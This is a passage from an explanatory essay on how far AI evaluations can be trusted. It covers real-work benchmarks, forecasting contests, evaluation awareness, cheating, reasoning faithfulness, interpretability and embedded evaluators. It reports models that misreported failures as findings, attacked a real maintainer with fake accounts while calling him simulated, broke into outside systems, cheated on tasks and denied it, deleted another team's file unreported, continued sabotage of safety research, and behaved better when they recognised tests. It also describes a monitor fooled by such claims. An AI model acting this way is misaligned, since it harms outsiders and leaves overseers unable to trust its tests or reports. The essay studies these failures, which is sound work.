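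Many benchmarks are also flawed. Quinn's *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks* describes a review in which the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities examined more than 440 safety benchmarks and found that most rely on vague definitions.

### Eleven tasks from one office

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group also tested models on its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same information as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch marked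 the results against the standards it sets for employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the same work from an employee or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which someone who read only the finding could easily have believed.

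*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a new round of real-work tests that Epoch published in November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index, so someone choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to prefer either. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results.

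That no model passed depends partly on which tasks Epoch counts. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always make models look unready. The conditions were also stricter than those of a real job, where a new employee can ask questions and revise a draft.

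The 17-point gap may not hold for other kinds of work. October's round had only 11 tasks, so a large lead on three of them could produce a gap of that size. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks the same two models in the opposite order. On its 206 difficult tasks, in fields such as chip design, law and finance, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An employer in another field should therefore treat either ranking as a reason to try both models on its own work.

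### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps) receives the original brief. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and ask whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

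The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Some of the rise probably came from better agent software, since the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5 with better software than it had used before. A client who runs the model with simpler software may get worse results.

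The judging is slow and partly subjective, but it covers things an automatic marker would miss, such as whether a room design looks right. Evaluators who compare an agent's work with a reference presumably know which is which, so they could unintentionally favor or penalize the agent. A blind comparison would remove that doubt with little extra work.

Fable 5.2 matched the professional on about two in five of the index's projects, but met Epoch's standard on none of Epoch's tasks. The tasks are different, and Epoch requires full marks on a list of criteria, while the index requires only work as good as one freelancer's. So a claim that a model "can do professional work" means little unless it specifies the work and the standard.

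The increase to 41.3% matters a great deal to a client who can recognise bad work. If a check catches every failure, trying the model first on a ten-hour project now saves time when the check takes less than about four hours. At the 2025 rate, the check had to take less than 15 minutes. A client who can't recognise bad work would still accept a failure more often than not.

### Forecasts that events can score

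Forecasting gives frontier models the track record most like the hurricane centre's, because every forecast can eventually be checked against what happened and nobody can train a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest for bots, programs that use AI models to make forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to May 2026, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions.

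Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots in each season. The comparison uses the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it probability *b* and the professionals gave it *q*, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(*b* / *q*).

A negative average means the professionals did better. The last column below converts each average into the probability the bots would give to an outcome if the professionals gave it 50%.

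| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 49% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | just under 50% |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is far too small to show the professionals were better. It doesn't prove the teams were equal either, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 would probably have shown up. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

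The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, trailing the professionals by about as much as the top bots did in 2024. A user at the start of a season doesn't know which bots will finish in the top ten, so they have to choose by earlier records.

People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot that Metaculus built on an ordinary Claude model came 33rd among 1,130 people in spring 2026. An AI system from Preseen, a specialist company, came third in the same contest. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot led the summer contest on August 20 and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time one had won.

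Winning a forecasting contest shows that a forecaster did better than its rivals, but not how far to trust it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means nothing if the questions were about whether the sun would rise. A user also needs to check how well calibrated the forecaster is on the type of question at hand.

Forecasters can also score well on another benchmark, ForecastBench, without forecasting skill. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But on some questions, forecasters can see the price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market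 price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of them, much as Clever Hans scored well by watching people who knew the answer, but it could not use this method on questions without a market.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar objection and adds that a model anchored to the market will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute. *Not So Fast* also cites Metaculus's finding that professionals beat bots "by a large margin", which was no longer true in the spring and summer of 2026. Its point about short-term questions still holds, because performance in a four-month contest is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2035 will be.

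### When the experts disagree

Research plans are much harder to score, because carrying one out can take months and a good idea can fail through bad luck. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore used expert opinion as the answer key. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each set of proposals, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores.

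Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the preferences that researchers still felt strongly about after talking, which raised agreement to 68%. They measured agreement with the other pair of researchers, who had not taken part in the same conversation, so it was not just the result of people persuading each other. Keeping only proposals whose scores were at least two points apart left 92 comparisons, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

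The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of these comparisons. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.5 (60/40), compared with about 3.3 for another expert (77/23). Even that small advantage over chance is uncertain, because with so few comparisons the margin of error is about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

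A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* argues that the test gave both the researchers and the model too little time. The researchers seem to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little before answering and could not search the web. More effort might improve both sets of answers, but it would not show whether the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals.

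*TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, so as not to rely on opinion. The models did badly, but its researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research. A laboratory could test models' judgment better by funding a random selection of proposals, including some that the experts and the model had rejected, and tracking the results. Until somebody does that, a low rating from a model is a reason to reread a research plan, but hardly a reason to drop it.

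### New versions, new tasks and repeated mistakes

Frontier models change within months, whereas a dog works with the same nose for years, although its training can slip. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch's tasks at 65%. In November, Fable's successor averaged 82%, while Astra's successor remained at 65%. By then, a company that had chosen either model based on the October tie would have been relying on outdated evidence. Kan and colleagues launched their benchmark on November 1, and within four weeks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot had all released notable models.

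A new version of a model can differ in more than accuracy. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra's safety filters were weaker than its predecessor's, but that the model itself refused some tasks that the old filters had blocked. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a version that is faster, cheaper and clearer than the last, but no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Employees who have learned to spot an old model's mistakes may need to learn to spot the new one's, especially if its wrong answers are more clearly written.

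A frontier model's work also has no fixed boundary. Standard 092 lists six explosives and four kinds of search, so a handler knows what a certificate covers. Nobody can list everything that people ask a model to do, and success at one task may reveal little about the next. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored above Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but three points below it on software engineering. Mollick (2026) adds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses are hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors or inventions. Because of this generality problem, a model that was "good at data analysis" in tests may still do badly on the analysis a user needs.

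Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, whereas a dog that learns to alert to marker pens affects only one team. If a flaw appears once in 10,000 uses, a tester who runs 300 cases has about a 97% chance of never seeing it, yet a million uses a day would produce about a hundred failures. Wide use also has an advantage, since users can report a rare fault soon after release and the developer can correct every copy at once.

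Asking the same model again may not expose a mistake. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes a test of 28 models on business tasks, which counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all five attempts. Fable 5 solved 57.8%. At one extreme, this could mean that it has about a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, since 0.9⁵ is about 59%. Taking the majority of three attempts would raise its accuracy to about 97%. At the other extreme, it could always succeed on 57.8% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, so repeating them would not help.

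Toloka, which sells data and testing to AI developers, found that some weaknesses persisted from one model to the next. Checking one model's answer with another may therefore help less than having a second examiner check a fingerprint match, since no two examiners in the FBI's studies made the same false match. An office can test this by giving two models the same cases and comparing how often both are wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent.

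### The price of testing again

The obvious remedy is to certify a model for one task at a time and test every new version before using it. Epoch AI did this informally when it handed part of its chart-making to a model. Hong and colleagues admit that grading real work takes more effort than running most benchmarks, and Epoch AI has advertised for a researcher whose duties include testing notable new models and updating the tasks.

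Suppose an office uses a model for 20 kinds of task and wants to show that the model fails less than 1% of the time on each. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 cases of each kind without a failure, or 6,000 cases in all. If marking a case takes 15 minutes, one round takes 1,500 hours. Testing four new versions a year would keep more than three people busy full-time. An office that would accept a limit of 10% needs only 30 cases of each kind, or 150 hours a round, which is practical for tasks where a mistake does little harm.

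An office can avoid some of that work when answers are short and fixed, such as a tax code for each invoice. A computer can compare the new version's answers with ones that staff have already marked, and people need to look only at the answers that differ. This doesn't work for reports and designs, where every answer is different. Having a model mark those is cheaper but risky, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An office could also keep an old version for longer, if the developer still offers it, and do without the improvements until it has time to test the new one.

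The test cases must stay private, or developers may train later models on them. But then outsiders can't judge whether the cases are any good. One solution is to let an independent tester see them, as laboratories do with proficiency tests, and to replace some every round.

Once a model is in use, an office can have staff grade a random sample of its outputs each week, including those nobody has complained about. The sample reflects the tasks people actually give the model and picks up errors that looked like good answers. It also shows how the model behaves on real work, which a test may not show if the model can detect that it is being tested. But sampling can't protect the first people to rely on a new version, so tasks where a mistake could do serious harm still need a test beforehand.

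## Frontier models that can recognise a test

A police force that certifies a dog, or an office that tries out a model on 300 private cases, assumes that the dog or model will behave at work as it did in the test. That assumption holds for a printed formula, which gives the same score whether or not it is being tested. But people can behave differently when they know they are being tested, which is why PCAST warned that fingerprint examiners might make more mistakes in casework than in a study they knew about. Frontier models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested.

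Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *m* of cases when it suspects nothing, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will then measure a rate of

(1 − *r*) × *m*.

A measured misbehaviour rate of 1% could come from a model that misbehaves 1% of the time and never recognises a test, or from one that misbehaves 10% of the time but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Running more tests of the same kind makes the 1% more precise, but doesn't show which of the two models was tested.

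### What gives a test away

A detection dog can get the answer from its handler's cues, as the horse Clever Hans did from his questioners', and a double-blind test prevents this. A model can also recognise a test from its contents, such as a company with an obviously invented name or a temptation that seems too convenient, and blinding the staff doesn't remove those hints. This is more like the case of the dog that alerted to an unfamiliar type of container, perhaps because it had learned that odd objects in a test bring rewards.

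A model can do more than a detection dog with a hint that it is being tested. The dog still searches for smells and sits down when it finds one. A model's training data may include descriptions of safety tests, and the model can work out what the testers hope to see and behave that way until the test is over. It can also conclude that nothing in the test is real, and behave worse.

Models were already fairly good at spotting tests in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues gave them transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

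It is harder to measure whether a model suspects, while it is working, that it is being tested. Researchers can count how often its chain of thought mentions the possibility, or they can ask it afterwards. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one set of simulated hacking exercises, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45% of the time. The 2% figure leaves out suspicions that the model didn't write down, and the 45% figure may include some that the question prompted.

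A model that recognises a test may still not know how to pass it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. Forkast reports that the model tried to game one of these tests, but was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples where it tried.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models consider whether they are being tested less often when tests are more realistic. But models are also getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of the simulated hacking exercises that its tools' results were fabricated.

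### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well models could hack by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and their usual safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model called the maintainer a "persona" who was part of the exercise.

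That could have been an honest mistake. AISI (2026) investigated this possibility in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe the experiments in full. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers also questioned it separately about the same situation.

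After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it kept attacking in three of 25 runs. The instruction usually worked, but with so few runs the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

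Mythos 5 would therefore have passed a safety test that only asked questions. Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the wording of the question, though. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three Claude models showed a clear gap.

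Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It took a file for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the system clock's year, 2026, which was correct, as evidence of a fake environment. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

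### Safer models or more suspicious ones

To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios in which earlier attempts at the assigned task had already failed.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
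| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved far better. They also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

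By the formula above, if Mythos 5.1 were as dangerous as Mythos 5 when it did not suspect a test, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the scenarios to bring its measured rate down from 60% to 0.3%. Recognition alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. But if its underlying rate were 6%, recognising 95% of the scenarios would be enough. That rate would still be a tenfold improvement on Mythos 5, but a company that took 0.3% as the risk in real work would underestimate it by a factor of 20.

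Other rates in the table are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% might overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, because it usually knew that the environment was fake, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

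AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. They are right, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. The claim could be used to excuse any attack, much as residual odour could be used to excuse any false alert by a dog. Models also make the claim outside tests, and OpenAI found it in 0.76% of its internal use.

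### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. The models were doing hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement about only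 around 1% of them.

In another experiment, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The rules are always recent in a short test, so a model may obey rules there that it would ignore later in a long job.

Anthropic also found that one reassuring outcome was probably luck. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from that point, the model usually kept going.

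Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of runs. In AISI's scenarios, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The tests differed in what they counted and how they were set up, so neither pair of figures is a general rate at which these models attack outsiders. In Anthropic's exercise, the two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

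### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Far more people ask a model to fix a program or tidy up files than to break into a network. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat at such jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

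GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. An office could work around the first model's fault once it knew which task to avoid, but it would have to check all of the second model's work.

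Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested. Low rates of misbehaviour are therefore less informative than high ones. Recognising the test could explain why a model behaved well, but it does little to explain away a harmful action such as deleting another team's file.

Cheating also distorts capability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the puzzle without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Telling them not to cheat, listing what was forbidden and threatening them with failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning.

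AISI had found cheating in all five models it tested on similar tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit it when asked. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and treats its rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases. A user who wants to know whether an agent cheated should therefore check what it did rather than rely on asking it.

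### Reading the reasoning

If a model might behave differently in tests, one alternative is to look for its reasons. AISI's investigators read Mythos 5's complete chain of thought and say they couldn't have understood the incident without it. Most users see less. Lack and colleagues point out that products often hide the reasoning or show a summary written by a smaller model.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When an inserted hint changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a shortcut earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they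 mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These results suggest that a model's stated reasoning can reveal a problem but often omits it. If the reasoning mentions using a hint, the model probably used it. But if a model uses hints in half of all cases and mentions them in a quarter of those, it has still used a hint in 43% of the cases where it mentions none.

The problem persists in later models. AISI gave several Claude models work in which somebody had already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* notes that in most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its output.

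Mythos 5's break-in exposed a different weakness. In its reasoning, the model described its actions openly but claimed that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later gave the transcript to a monitor, an AI system that checks a model's reasoning for misconduct. The monitor accepted the claim and raised no alarm. Anthropic's usual filters on hacking requests were off during the exercise. They would have blocked the attack, and they don't depend on the model correctly identifying whether its environment is real.

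### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they should aim for something like a brain scan, which could reveal a tendency to deceive even if the model's behaviour did not. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems this way by 2027.

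Amodei's evidence included an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues had published the month before. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some using interpretability tools. The fourth team, which failed, could only talk to the model. But the other three could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show that they needed interpretability tools.

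Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of optimism within weeks, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Current tools capture only part of what happens in a model, and researchers seldom know the right answer to compare their findings with. A tool might find signs of deception, but it might also miss them, so finding none doesn't rule deception out. Nanda didn't think testing behaviour would be reliable either. He wanted researchers to use both interpretability and behavioural tests, along with other safeguards, and to expect each to fail sometimes.

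Interpretability has since helped testers study evaluation awareness. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal patterns that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was a test. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often in some tests. This suggests that the model had been behaving better because it recognised the tests, and it gives testers a way to look for this effect without relying on what the model writes. Suppressing a pattern may have other effects, so the higher rate isn't necessarily the rate at which the model would misbehave outside a test.

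The September 2026 assessment is closer to what Nanda expected. Anthropic's tools "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. One tool describes that state in paragraphs of ordinary language, which can include fabricated details, and another gives only scores for single words. Anthropic's researchers say they trusted the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, despite the flaws in both. They used the tools on a transcript they already knew was bad, which is easier than finding the problem before release.

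Users need a reason to trust an interpretability tool, just as they do with the explanation tools that Durán and Jongsma discussed. Researchers could provide one by planting faults in models, as Marks and colleagues did, and counting how many the tool finds and how often it flags models without them. But faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones, which is the same difficulty that detection dogs face with planted explosives.

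### How far good behaviour carries

Testers would need fewer scenarios if a model that behaved well in some situations could be relied on in others. In May 2026, Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on cases like those in the test also reduced misconduct in the test but didn't improve results on separate audits.

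The second result points to a risk in how developers respond to incidents. Anthropic now includes a version of the Mythos 5 exercise in its pre-release tests. If it also trained models on similar exercises, the models would probably do better on that test without necessarily being safer in other situations.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, went further and said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. But someone who sees only the finished model can't tell which kind produced its good behaviour. They would have to test it in situations unlike any the developer trained it on, so they would need to know what the training covered.

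### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, but developers hold most of those records. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which was discovered only when staff were gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done without its help, and found no other incidents as serious.

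On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company, each within a set scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay matters more for a frontier model than for most products, because a report that arrives two months late may describe a version users have already replaced.

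The comparison with bank examiners overstates how independent these evaluators are. Examiners get their powers from the law, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. METR and the others work by agreement with the developer, and an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be tactful. For example, METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's incidents had an initial term of eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension.

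Independent certification of explosive detection dogs has strengths that evaluation inside a laboratory lacks. Standard 092 has a published pass mark, and the handler can't edit the result. But the certifying officials see only the test. Evaluators inside a laboratory can read a model's full reasoning and question the people who trained it about what the training covered. If they also have access to records of real use, they can compare the model's conduct there with its conduct in tests and measure the difference, which certifying officials have to assume is negligible.
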